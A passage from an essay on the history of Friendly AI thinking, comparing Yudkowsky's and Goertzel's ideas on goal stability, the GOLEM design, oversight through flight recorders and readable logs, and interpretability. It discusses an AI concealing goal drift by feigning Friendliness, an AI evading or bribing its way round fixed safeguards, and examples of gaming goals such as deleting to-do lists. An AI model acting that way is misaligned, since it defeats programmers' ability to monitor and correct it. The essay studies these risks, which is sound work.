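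He also wanted two layers of protection. The team would estimate how bad problems would get, then build one layer for problems twice as bad and another for problems ten times as bad. If the first layer ever failed, the team should give up tournaments or at least strengthen the second. These margins are sensible, but the layers may not be independent, because the AI under test would also watch its altered self, and a flaw in its judgement could weaken both.

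### Why not evolve whole AIs?

Another way to improve an AI is to copy it many times with random changes, test the copies and keep the best. Yudkowsky thought this was wasteful. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test a change. It can use 990 units to think of one good change, or 90 units to think of each of ten. Random changes take almost no computing power to generate, so it could test about a hundred of them. Random changes may be best for a tiny routine that takes little computing power to test, but testing a whole AI takes so much that it makes sense to think hard about every change first.

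His safety objection was more serious. Suppose the copies compete at chess, and the original AI wants to win only because it believes that winning serves Friendliness. A copy that simply wants to win will play just as well with less machinery. Because the tournament selects only for winning, random changes will eventually destroy both Friendliness and the AI's understanding of why winning matters. A purpose survives a tournament only if the tests happen to measure it, whereas an AI that improves itself deliberately can reject a change because it foresees the damage to its purpose.

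Yudkowsky considered ways to make evolution less dangerous, such as evolving single components, not evolving the goal system, and having the AI screen each change before testing it. He concluded that such a project might work but would still be substantially less safe than self-modification. Novamente's use of evolution was close to the limited kind he accepted, since MOSES evolved small programs inside a larger system.

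### How hard is it to preserve a goal?

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. The easiest was keeping a well-specified property constant while a goal system modifies itself, which he called "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and designing a framework for the constant property that would not automatically wipe out humanity was hardest.

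He wanted the AI to preserve its goal with a probability of almost 100% at each step, and he listed merely probabilistic self-modification among the ways to destroy the human species. Even a small chance of failure adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that demands proof before handing over to a successor therefore has a problem even if the successor uses exactly the same rules of proof, because the first AI can't prove that those rules are reliable. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 and found only partial solutions.

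### GOLEM

The problem was less urgent for Goertzel's team. The developmental scheme Goertzel used for Novamente in 2007 put complete self-modification after abstract reasoning and deep reflection on the self, in a stage beyond any that humans reach. Novamente was still at the infant stage, and Goertzel wanted to be sure it had mastered each stage before it went on to the next.

By March 2010 he had a design in mind. He called a system "steadfast" if it continues to pursue the same goals over a long period, and separated this from the question of which goals it should have. When he described his ideas to a Chinese friend, she joked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals. Goertzel realised that his design already had one. He first named it after the joke and then renamed it GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning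 Meta-architecture, as he explained in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010). GOLEM is a frame that engineers could put around OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente, or around some other AI. It has seven parts:

- The Goal Evaluator, the "parent", scores possible future worlds by how well they fulfil the goal.
- The Historical Repository stores the system's past states and actions, and what it knew about its surroundings.
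- The Operating Program controls what the system does now.
- The Predictor estimates how likely a given Operating Program is to lead to a given future.
- The Searcher looks for better programs.
- The Tester checks a new Predictor by seeing how well it would have predicted the past.
- The Metaprogram uses the Searcher to find better Operating Programs, Predictors and Searchers, and divides computing power among these three searches.

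The system replaces its Operating Program when it finds one with a higher expected score:

expected score(P) = Σ P(W | P) × G(W)

Here P is a candidate program, W is a possible future, P(W | P) is the Predictor's estimate that P will lead to W, and G(W) is the Goal Evaluator's score. As an invented example, suppose the goal is to cure a disease, and a future scores 100 if people have a cure and 0 if they don't. The current program has a 60% chance of success, so it scores 60. One candidate has a 70% chance and scores 70. Another is far more intelligent but would spend most of its time on chess, so it has a 40% chance and scores 40. GOLEM installs the candidate that scores 70.

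Goertzel then made preserving the frame part of the goal, so a candidate that would dismantle the Goal Evaluator now gets a lower score. The Operating Program can become more intelligent without limit, but the standard for judging its replacements stays outside it. Goertzel believed that one could very likely prove such a system steadfast, assuming that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He got partway through a proof, but published in a journal what he described in *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) as an "informal but careful argument".

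GOLEM does not allow full self-modification, because the Tester and the Metaprogram are fixed. Engineers could still read those parts, but the Operating Program might become impossible for them to understand.

Mike Tintner, a member of a mailing list on the Singularity, objected that a steadfast AGI was a contradiction. People can convert from religion to atheism or from selfishness to altruism, and Tintner thought that a system that couldn't do this would only be narrow AI. Goertzel asked him to imagine a man whose only aim is to please a god on a mountain. If the god asks for new science and art, the man can be extremely creative. This is a good reply to the charge that a fixed goal makes a mind rigid. Whether a general intelligence must also be able to give up its highest goal seems partly a matter of definition.

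Abram Demski, another member, found a more technical difficulty. The Goal Evaluator has to judge whole future worlds, which takes a lot of intelligence. If a second AGI improves it, that AGI needs its own Goal Evaluator, and so on. As Goertzel rephrased it, Demski suggested keeping a slow, basic evaluator and having the Searcher find faster programs that give approximately the same answers. Goertzel adopted the suggestion because he thought this search would give the system no reason to cheat, since its only aim would be an accurate approximation. But when GOLEM looks for the Operating Program with the highest score, it may find one whose future the approximation misjudges, much as Yudkowsky's imaginary network misjudged the smiley faces.

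Goertzel knew that GOLEM left much of the problem to the Goal Evaluator. He suspected that the hard part was updating the goals as the world changed while preserving their spirit, because that spirit is very subjective.

### The dispute over proof

Yudkowsky wanted something close to a mathematical guarantee. In a comment that Goertzel quoted in March 2010, he explained that the proof would cover only the AI's thinking, which happens inside a highly predictable processor. The proof would show that the AI tries to achieve its goal given its beliefs, and that it preserves this whole property when it modifies itself. Goertzel called this "internal" Friendliness and distinguished it from "physical" Friendliness, meaning good results in the world. He imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. An AI could then be provably Friendly inside its processor and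 still bring disaster. Yudkowsky had never claimed to rule that out, so the example shows that a proof would have limited value, but not that it is impossible.

The two camps had recently been partners. In 2008 Yudkowsky's institute and Novamente jointly paid to start OpenCog, and Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. The institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. When Goertzel blogged about his project in 2010, some of the institute's sympathisers told him that building AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone.

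He replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel said he could find no clear written argument for it, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
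2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably Friendly at the start, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

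He agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises, and he found the first premise reasonably plausible. He thought the second was wrong because human values had changed a great deal over history and seemed robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible only after an AI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong view on how likely the fourth premise was.

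He also doubted that anyone could deliver the proof. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal, and people mostly understand their own values through experience and empathy. He suspected that any system with realistic computing power has to be somewhat unpredictable to be highly intelligent. He thought GOLEM might be provably safe, and closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had published, but it would take far too much computing to build. GOLEM is only weak evidence for his view, because a better design might need less computing.

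Goertzel preferred to learn by experiment. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and work out a theory from the results. People could then decide what to do next, possibly including a pause. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Pitt turned this approach into recommendations, including keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and involving people closely in them.

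Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard, that an AI with the wrong goal may behave well while it is weak, also applies to this plan. Studying artificial toddlers might not show how more capable systems would behave. Goertzel's answer depends on his expectation of gradual progress, which would give researchers time to study systems at every level. He admitted that he couldn't estimate the chance of a hard takeoff with any confidence, and that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, so his position required accepting a risk of unknown size. He thought delay would also do harm, because advanced AGI could cure diseases and help protect people from other technologies. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, began a public exchange with him in January 2012. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) lists their points of agreement, including the view that humanity was on a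 risky course in general.

Goertzel continued to recommend GOLEM for more than a decade, though in 2021 he conceded that it might be hard to show formally that a GOLEM based on OpenCog would improve at a useful rate. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a later version of OpenCog, still includes GOLEM as a sketch of relatively safe self-modification. There, Goertzel sees no rational reason to expect such systems to drift into megalomania, and suspects that any tendency would be towards compassion.

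Goertzel later changed his mind about the fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he wrote that the problem of preserving goals would never have a full solution that was both general and realistic. He now expected an AI to find ways around any part it couldn't change, or to persuade or bribe somebody to change it. Instead, he proposed "metagoals", goals about how the AI should revise its goals. Some would lead it towards stable goals, and others would let its goals change at a moderate pace.

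One version uses the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose F is the AI's procedure for revising itself, and d(x, y) measures how different two versions of the AI are. F is a contraction if there is a number c below 1 such that, for all x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

If c is 1/2, two versions that start 8 units apart are at most 4 apart after one revision, then 2, then 1. Under the theorem, repeated revision always approaches a single end point, where further revision changes nothing. Goertzel applied the idea to probabilities of how the AI will behave and only sketched the proofs. Even a full proof would guarantee only that the AI settles down, not that it settles on good goals. The end point depends on the revision procedure, not the AI's starting point, so designers would have to build whatever they wanted to preserve into the procedure.

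The best-known theoretical design that requires proof is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which changes its own code only when it can prove that the change will increase its expected success. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* reports that practical systems built on language models use tests instead, because such proofs are intractable. Testing is much closer to Goertzel's experimental method than to Yudkowsky's guarantee. It also has a weakness Yudkowsky had found in evolution, since a test preserves a goal only if it measures that goal.

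## What the programmers were expected to see

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to follow an AI's thinking while it worked, rather than depend on tests alone. He did not assume that a mind would be readable just because people had designed it. CFAI proposed a rule for the AI to follow and two kinds of record for its programmers to keep.

### Mistakes that show and failures that don't

Yudkowsky expected ordinary mistakes to be easy to notice. On page 97 he imagined a programmer who regularly asks an AI for the time in the evening, between 6:22 and 6:53. After eight weeks, the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, now in the habit of starting its answer with "six", replies that it is 6:13. The AI has no reason to hide the mistake, and would want to break the habit once it understood the problem. Yudkowsky thought such mistakes would appear many times in harmless forms before one did serious damage,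 and would become rarer as the AI became more intelligent.

On page 127 Yudkowsky wrote that a mature AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably realise that it and its programmers were now opponents. Its best plan would be to "feign Friendliness" until it was far more intelligent than they were. Programmers might therefore see fewer and fewer mistakes while the failure they feared most didn't show in the AI's behaviour.

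He acknowledged that the AI might instead confess and bargain, for example by agreeing to stay in storage until it could have a citizen's rights. About six billion people were alive in 2001, so an equal share of the solar system was one six-billionth. An AI that valued the whole system at exactly six billion times that share would be indifferent between a guaranteed share and a one in six billion chance of taking everything. With any better chance, it would prefer concealment. Most people would take the guaranteed share, because each further gain matters less to them.

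### The rule against concealment

The rule on page 89 is "Never try to conceal your actions or cognitive state from your human programmers." Yudkowsky called it an *ethical injunction*, meaning a rule that an AI should follow without exception because it is more likely to break the rule by mistake than for a good reason. If a young AI predicts that its programmers would panic and rewrite it on learning its thoughts, they would probably be right to panic, because they know far more about Friendliness than it does. The AI therefore has a reason to follow the rule even if it does not regard concealment as bad in itself.

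He did not think the rule could apply forever, since he could easily imagine wanting a vastly superhuman AI to hide its actions from him. But a young AI that decides it is intelligent enough to drop the rule has probably gone wrong, like a person who feels too altruistic to be corrupted by power. He tentatively proposed letting the AI drop the rule once it exceeded human intelligence by a healthy margin. He thought this was probably safe because an AI, unlike a person, would not overestimate itself just because a rule was inconvenient.

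Yudkowsky conceded on page 91 that an AI that had already gone wrong might not care about the rule, and that one still Friendly enough to obey it might not need it. He thought the rule would be mainly useful earlier, when a Friendly AI could help its programmers prepare for a later version of itself that was not Friendly.

### Observe, compare, correct

The rule protects a process, set out on pages 109 and 110, by which programmers repair an AI's idea of Friendliness. As an invented example, suppose an AI that manages people's to-do lists has come to believe that it has helped a person when their list is empty. The repair would go as follows:

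1. The AI's thinking produces something that programmers can observe, such as a line on a monitor showing that it is considering deleting a list.
2. The programmers work out what the AI is thinking and, from that, what it currently takes Friendliness to be. In this case, they realise that it is counting empty lists.
3. They compare this with their own, better idea of Friendliness, and note that people want the tasks done.
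4. They plan a correction, such as an explanation of why people write lists, and predict its effect.
5. They make the correction and it has the predicted effect. The AI's idea of Friendliness improves, and so does its behaviour.

A Friendly AI wants the result of the last step, so it has a reason to protect the earlier steps. Yudkowsky thought such an AI would see hiding its thoughts as working against its own goals.

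Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Yudkowsky specified that the programmers form a "(correct)" model of the AI, but the process contains no step that ensures the model is correct. The fifth step provides a partial check, because a correction based on the wrong diagnosis will often have an unexpected effect. But two diagnoses can predict the same effect. If the AI really believes that it has helped people when they stop looking at their lists, the explanation might stop the deletions anyway, and the programmers would conclude that they had been right about the empty lists.

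### What the AI would have to understand

Programmers could simply write code that blocks certain actions, such as switching off a log, but it would block only the actions they had thought of. For the rule to cover anything else, the AI has to understand what concealment is. According to pages 108 to 111, it would need to be able to represent:

- its programmers, their beliefs, and in particular their beliefs about the AI;
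- the fact that they observe its actions and thoughts and draw conclusions from them;
- the connection between this evidence and their conclusions, so that it can recognise a plan that would give them a false belief or keep a true one from them;
- the possibility that they know more about Friendliness than it does, which requires it to think of Friendliness as something separate from its current goals;
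- the whole process of correction, and why the process is worth having;
- a future version of itself that has gone wrong and wants to hide it;
- programmers who are themselves badly mistaken and are about to make it worse.

An AI that understood all this could extend the rule by itself. It would see that it should not disable the interface programmers use to change it, or show them accurate data in a misleading form. If somebody deleted the rule, the AI could reinvent it.

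The last item on the list is a real objection to the rule, because hiding something from badly mistaken programmers could be the Friendly thing to do. Yudkowsky replied that the AI's reasons might look the same to it whether the fault was in the programmers or in itself, and that a fault in the AI was both more likely and more disastrous. He gave no figures, but suppose a future version of the AI concludes in 100 cases that it ought to hide something, and its own goals are at fault in 95 of them. A safeguard that blocks all 100 attempts stops 95 harmful ones and 5 good ones, while a safeguard that the future AI can lift whenever it feels justified stops none. The present AI can work this out while it is still Friendly, and should choose the stricter safeguard.

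Yudkowsky admitted that giving an AI even a skeleton of this understanding would take considerable effort. According to LOGI, the AI would also have to form most of the concepts itself, and these could be subtly wrong, just as its concept of "five" could be. For example, it might think its programmers knew a fact once it had appeared on a screen, even if they had not understood it. The rule meant to let programmers check the AI's concepts would therefore depend on some of the hardest concepts the AI had to learn.

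### Why the AI was supposed to agree

Yudkowsky thought safeguards would fail if programmers imposed them on an unwilling AI. The programmers would have to add inhibitions to protect the first ones, then more to stop the AI from thinking along new lines, until every gain in its intelligence became a threat. He called this the "Adversarial Swamp". The programmers would also lose their best source of information about the AI's thinking, because an AI, unlike a person, could read its own source code and replay a train of thought in slow motion.

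Yudkowsky therefore wanted safeguards to rest on *unity of will*, in which the AI and its programmers reach the same decision because they share aims and knowledge, even when the decision restricts the AI. On page 106, he gives the example of John Doe telling Sally Smith that his philosophy is "Look out for John Doe". She hears advice to look out for Sally Smith. But two people judging whether a third is trustworthy can expect to more or less agree. Yudkowsky expected an AI without the human bias in its own favour to agree similarly with its programmers about the precautions it needed.

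He did not think small disagreements would spoil this. If the AI thinks the sky is sea-green and the programmers think it is turquoise, better evidence should lead both to the actual colour, so they can leave the question for later. The AI also has a reason to keep the programmers' cooperation. If that cooperation is worth 50 units to it, and it considers their plan 10 units worse than its own, it will follow their plan and can argue afterwards.

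Programmers had to earn this trust by being honest. On page 64 Yudkowsky warned them against telling an AI that something was 99% certain when they thought it was 80% certain. If one in five such statements were false, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%, and a deliberate exaggeration would make it doubt everything else they had told it.

This is a good argument about an AI that shares its programmers' goals and is slightly mistaken. But with the same invented numbers, an AI that considers their plan 60 units worse than its own will stop cooperating. An AI confident in a badly mistaken idea of Friendliness is the most likely to see such a large difference, so unity of will is weakest when programmers most need it. The comparison with the sky is also too favourable, because anyone can look up and check a colour, but nobody can check an idea of Friendliness as directly. If the AI's goals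 have been replaced altogether, unity of will is gone, and on Yudkowsky's own account the AI would pretend otherwise.

He recognised part of this problem on page 210, while arguing against government regulation. He wrote that an inspector might manage to verify that a project used particular design features, but asked how anyone would verify that unity of will had been maintained. Verifying this is just as hard for the project's own programmers. They could ask the AI and watch what it did, but to check its answers they would need a record that did not depend on its honesty.

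### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky described such a record on pages 127 to 129 and called it a *flight recorder*. It relies on hardware that always does the same thing when it receives the same inputs at the same times. The team records every input to the AI, including keystrokes, sensor data and source code changes, with timing accurate to one clock tick. The team can then rebuild the AI's exact state at any past moment by replaying the inputs from the beginning. The recorder has to capture the inputs before they reach anything the AI controls, and store them in a form that neither the AI nor the staff can alter.

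One use of the recorder is to replay the AI's entire life and confirm that nothing affected it except the recorded inputs, not even a single bit flipped by radiation. This requires the recorder to have been running since the first moments of the first AI that passed anything on to its successors. Yudkowsky was especially concerned about "concepts, memories, neural networks, or other non-human-readable material". He grouped a designed AI's concepts, from which it would build its goals, with neural networks, so he evidently did not think that designing the machinery that formed the concepts would let people read them.

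He considered the second use more important. An AI that had successfully hidden a change in its goals would look normal afterwards, so without a recorder, someone would have to notice the intention at the time. With a recorder, people could search the recording for that intention years later using better tools, so the concealment would also have to withstand any method of analysis invented later.

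A full replay takes as much computing as the AI has used in its whole life, so checking a three-year-old project might take another three years. Regular snapshots reduce the computing needed to examine a particular moment. If the team saves a complete copy every Sunday night, it can rebuild the AI's state on Thursday night by re-running four days. But it still has to preserve or simulate the original hardware, which might be a large network of machines, and write all the tools for examining the snapshots without any help from the AI. Yudkowsky expected programmers to find writing these tools extremely onerous. He concluded that only very large and very well-funded projects could have a flight recorder, and that his own institute was unlikely to have one at the start. He thought it would reduce anxiety much more than it reduced risk, but that a project with enough money should still build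 one.

A flight recorder preserves everything that happened in the AI, but not an explanation of it. On page 117 Yudkowsky quoted Lenat's account of the EURISKO rule that took credit for other rules' discoveries. Lenat's team examined the rule and "could not understand at first what it was doing that was so terrific". They had its code, in the language they programmed in, but understood it only after monitoring it carefully as it ran. They also knew where to look, because the rule had a suspiciously high score. People searching a snapshot of a mature AI would have far more material and perhaps no such clue.

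### The readable log

For projects with less money, Yudkowsky proposed a "poor man's flight recorder". The programmers and the AI would together build a subsystem that automatically summarises the AI's thoughts in a form people can read and writes the summaries to storage that the AI can't alter. If the AI ever formed an intention to hide something, the intention would already be on record. On page 130 he listed three conditions for this to work:

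1. The desire to hide something has to be visible at the level that the log records.
2. A person who analyses the log with trustworthy tools has to be able to recognise the desire for what it is.
3. The log has to record the desire before the AI can plan and carry out the concealment.

The first condition is uncertain even for an AI built on LOGI. The log would record the AI's thoughts, but perhaps not the processes that suggest and select them. If the fault was in those processes, the log might show only their results.

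The second condition depends on what the AI's concepts mean. If the summaries of the AI with the to-do lists used the English word "help" for its concept of helping, programmers would read that it wanted to help people and might see nothing wrong until it considered deleting a list. They would also have to distinguish a desire to hide from ordinary disagreement. Yudkowsky thought it healthy for a young AI to mark a correction as probably wrong but go along with it for the time being because it was unsure of itself. He called this a crucial part of cooperating with people, so a log with no disagreement would not necessarily be a good sign.

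The third condition is partly an engineering problem, since the log must be fast and write directly to protected storage. The AI's role in building the log is a further weakness. Yudkowsky insisted that nobody could fully trust the full flight recorder's tool for examining past states if the AI might have touched it in any way. The log, a less demanding substitute, gives up that independence and relies on the AI having been Friendly when it helped build it. He claimed only that the log was "better than nothing".

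Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something similar to read. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report that monitoring this text catches a good deal of misbehaviour that the models' actions alone would not reveal, but that the text often omits things that influenced the answers. It is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of a model's aims.

### What Goertzel expected to learn by teaching

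Goertzel relied much less on reading the system. Novamente kept records of its own activity to guide its learning and reasoning. An engineer could presumably have read them too, along with the lists of goals the system was considering and procedures that were ready to run, but would have had difficulty knowing what the entries meant. Goertzel wrote in his account of the Easter egg hunt that many Atoms stood for nothing a person could describe briefly in English.

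Goertzel thought AGI could succeed only if designers carefully envisioned how the whole system would behave before building and testing it in detail, and he wrote the Easter egg story as an exercise of that kind. After that, they would teach the system and watch it. In *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), he described his work at the time as finding out how to get a "baby Novamente" to develop the right mental structures by interacting with a simulated world. He took a similar approach to ethics. In *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel suggested that an AGI should act on a logically coherent set of principles and should find examples of them in what it does and observes.

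In his 2002 essay on AI morality, Goertzel warned that an AGI might delete the moral rules its programmers had given it, or reinterpret the words in them. Programmers who checked would notice a deletion, but a reinterpreted rule would still be worded exactly as they had written it, even though it now meant something else to the system. Goertzel therefore had a reason not to rely on goals that programmers could write down and look up later. He also guessed that Yudkowsky's Friendliness goal was extremely likely to fail when an AI modified itself.

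Teaching was still central a decade later. Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations include giving an AGI the ability to acquire ethical knowledge and instructing it in ethics at each stage of its development. None of the nine headings mentions examining what the system has learned. Goertzel and Pitt did favour publishing the source code so that outsiders could find flaws in the design, and cited a saying among open-source programmers, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." This was a change from Novamente, whose details the company had kept secret. Publication would let many more people check the mechanism, but the published code would not contain the unnamed Atoms that a particular system had built from its own experience.

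## Does an explicit goal system tell programmers what the AI wants?

The idea that programmers could learn an AI's motives by looking up its goals depends on an argument that neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel spelled out, and both men doubted parts of it. It has five premises:

1. The AI stores its goal as a distinct item.
2. Programmers can read that item.
3. Its terms mean the same thing inside the AI as they mean to the programmers.
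4. The goal governs what the AI does.
5. All of this stays true as the AI learns.

If all five are true, anyone who reads the goal knows what the AI wants, but if any is false, programmers may read the goal correctly and still be mistaken about the AI. Programmers can ensure that the AI stores its goal in a distinct place because they write the mechanism. Whether they can understand the goal depends largely on content the AI has learned, and whether the goal governs the AI depends on how the whole system operates.

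### A place for the goal

CFAI gives the AI a single supergoal, so programmers would know where to look for its goal. But under external reference semantics, the description stored there is only the AI's current approximation of Friendliness. Reading it would show programmers what the AI currently takes Friendliness to be, but to know what it might aim at later, they would also have to know how it revises the description in response to new evidence.

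Engineers could also inspect Novamente's Supergoal Pool. An Atom counts as a top-level goal because it is in the pool, whatever the Atom itself contains. Inspecting the pool works well for goals that programmers put there, but badly for the "Hard" values, such as the happiness of others, which Goertzel wanted to train and expected to be spread over many nodes and links.

The full design also divides Novamente into units for jobs such as language and vision. Goertzel specified that units could send each other Atoms but could not link directly to Atoms in another unit. The language and vision units might therefore have separate Atoms for "egg". An engineer who read a goal in one unit would have to check that its concepts had the same meaning in the other units.

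### Reading Atoms that have no names

Most of Novamente's Atoms had no English labels, but engineers could partly make up for this by adding their own. An engineer could study an Atom, decide that it stood for "under the couch", and type that in as its label. If English has no short expression for what an Atom represents, any label will be partly wrong, and the next engineer may trust it.

Suppose an engineer opens a goal and finds that the system counts it as achieved when Atom 4471 is true. Atom 4471 has no label, so the engineer follows its links. If every Atom links to ten new ones, the first step leads to 10 Atoms, the third to 1,000 and the fourth to 10,000. Most of these have no labels either.

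The best defence of Novamente here is that most Atoms have truth values, which Goertzel said gave them a logical meaning. The engineer could query the system for what follows from Atom 4471, or show it various scenes in AGISim and see when the Atom becomes true. If that happens only when the teacher claps, the engineer has a reasonable guess at what the Atom means. But testing one Atom has the same weakness as testing the whole system, because the Atom might also respond to something the engineer never thought to show it.

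Luke Muehlhauser examined the general problem in 2013 in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (MIRI is the later name of Yudkowsky's institute). He described a common view that AI systems based on logic are easier to inspect than those based on statistics, and then raised doubts about it. One doubt was about scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayes net with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure that this would still be true with 100,000 of each. (A Bayes net is a network that records how the probability of one thing depends on others.)

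A large set of rules is much harder to understand than a small one. At one rule a minute, an engineer can read 200 rules in under three and a half hours, but 100,000 rules would take about 42 weeks at 40 hours a week. The engineer also has to know how the rules affect each other, and the number of pairs grows from 19,900 to about five billion. Some faults involve more than two rules.

Muehlhauser thought Bayes nets might have an advantage at that size because people can ask one what it "believes about X". In *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, an online discussion of his article, a reader objected that this assumes some node means exactly X and that we know which one. Another reader replied that a Bayes net can answer many questions that don't correspond to any single node, such as how likely A is given B. That is true, but someone still has to know what A and B stand for. Muehlhauser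 had conceded in a footnote that a Bayes net with hundreds of nodes that match no intuitive human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network. The same problem applies to Novamente, because its explicit format does little to help a reader who can't tell what the items stand for.

The small programs that Novamente evolves may be hard to read for another reason. MIRI quotes Melanie Mitchell, a co-creator of Copycat, as saying that evolved programs in general are often very long, with many irrelevant pieces attached to the part that does the work, and that it is sometimes almost impossible to find that part by hand. Goertzel and Pennachin's plan to divide large problems into small ones would have helped, because short programs have less room for irrelevant pieces.

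Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system and how much from the tools for inspecting it. As an example of the harm poor tools can do, he cited Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that US forces shot down partly because a warship's missile system had an unclear display. Good tools could have made Novamente much more transparent. For instance, a viewer might show the engineer the ten scenes in which an unlabelled Atom came closest to being true. This would probably work better for "under the couch" than for an abstract idea with no typical scene.

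Programmers can have full access to an AI's data without understanding it. If scientists copied a human brain into a computer, they could search every bit of it like a database, but Muehlhauser thought it would still be mostly a black box with present knowledge. Engineers could likewise print out a goal in Novamente, but whether they could understand it would depend on the labels, the size of the network and the quality of their tools.

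### McDermott and the hamburger

A goal with English labels may be more misleading than one without them. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked his colleagues' habit of giving impressive names to parts of their programs. According to a blog post by Paine (2009), McDermott thought that hacker culture and the need to explore weird ideas had together crippled the field's self-discipline.

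McDermott objected to names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". In a passage that appears in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question until proven innocent, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He recommended calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

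He applied the same test to semantic networks, which store knowledge as named items joined by named relations. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND with a relation called IS-A. If the programmer changes STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program works exactly as before, because the reader, not the program, had been supplying the name's meaning. But the link now reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked much more dubious.

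Yudkowsky took the test further in the essay *Truly Part of You*. He replaced every name, which left G1071(G1072, G1073), and asked whether the program was about hamburgers, apples or happiness. He wrote that suggestive names, once deleted, "don't grow back". In LOGI, he wrote that if every item in a semantic network were randomly renamed, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". He called the mistake of trusting the names the "naming-makes-it-so fallacy".

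Some knowledge survives renaming. Yudkowsky imagined a research team that entered every sum as a separate fact. He thought even a Martian could deduce that the resulting table represented arithmetic after someone scrambled the names. For example, only one item leaves every other item unchanged when added to it, so that item must be zero. A big semantic network with many kinds of relation might also contain more clues to its meaning than he allowed. The renaming test therefore shows whether anything besides the names fixes the meaning, and in some networks the structure may partly fix it.

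Programmers who review code can be misled in the same way. In the discussion of Muehlhauser's article, one reader argued that reviewers learn what each piece of a program is for from its name, and then test it less thoroughly. A routine may correctly do the job it was named for but fail 0.01% of the time at two jobs that somebody added later. The reader even suggested that programmers should test a disguised version of their own program, believing that another team had written it.

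LOGI has a good answer to McDermott. Its concept kernels work directly on what the AI perceives and imagines, so the AI doesn't need the names. If someone renames "red" as G0025, an engineer can still work out what it means by showing the AI a series of objects and seeing which ones it accepts, or by reading the kernel and finding that it describes a range of colours. But because a concept's meaning comes from what it does, the programmers' label for it can be wrong. They might label a concept "five" when the AI has really learned to detect things that take about 20 milliseconds to process.

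A goal made of learned concepts is therefore only as clear as those concepts. Suppose a library has an AI that learned all its concepts from the library's records, and its goal is "readers get the books they asked for". In those records, a reader gets a book when staff scan it out. One day a reader doesn't come to collect a book, so the AI marks it as scanned out and leaves it on the shelf. By its own understanding of "get", it has achieved the goal. Librarians who read the goal would have seen nothing wrong, because the wording doesn't show what the AI learned "get" to mean.

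Uncertainty also grows with the number of concepts. The sentence depends on what the AI means by "reader", "get", "book" and "asked for". If the programmers are 95% sure they understand each of the four, and their mistakes are independent, they can be only about 81% sure they understand them all. A goal such as Friendliness would involve many more concepts, most of them harder to check than "book".

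Careful designers can fix the meaning of knowledge they enter themselves. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, listed six things that a record saying the size of ships is "large" could mean, including that every ship is large, that there are many ships, or that the program's data about ships takes up a lot of memory. He stored the different meanings separately. For instance, the entry for a weapon called the energy gun had a score of 100 for how useful the gun was on a ship, and a separate score of 400 for how useful the entry had been to the program. Someone who confused the two would seriously misread what the program valued. Separating meanings protects well against ambiguity, but a person has to notice the ambiguity first, which is much harder when the AI forms its own concepts.

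### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

McDermott's objection to the name "GOAL" also applies to the premise that the goal governs what the AI does. A data structure called "GOAL" is only a goal if the rest of the system acts on it. Both designs satisfy this premise on paper, because supergoals give subgoals their desirability in CFAI and their resources in Novamente. Nobody ran either goal system at full scale, so the best evidence comes from EURISKO.

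EURISKO had an explicit measure of what it should value, though no single supergoal. Every concept and rule had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose when it proved useful and fell when it didn't. Each also had a record of who had created it. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how these records all contained Lenat's name at first, but the names of EURISKO's own rules gradually appeared in more of them.

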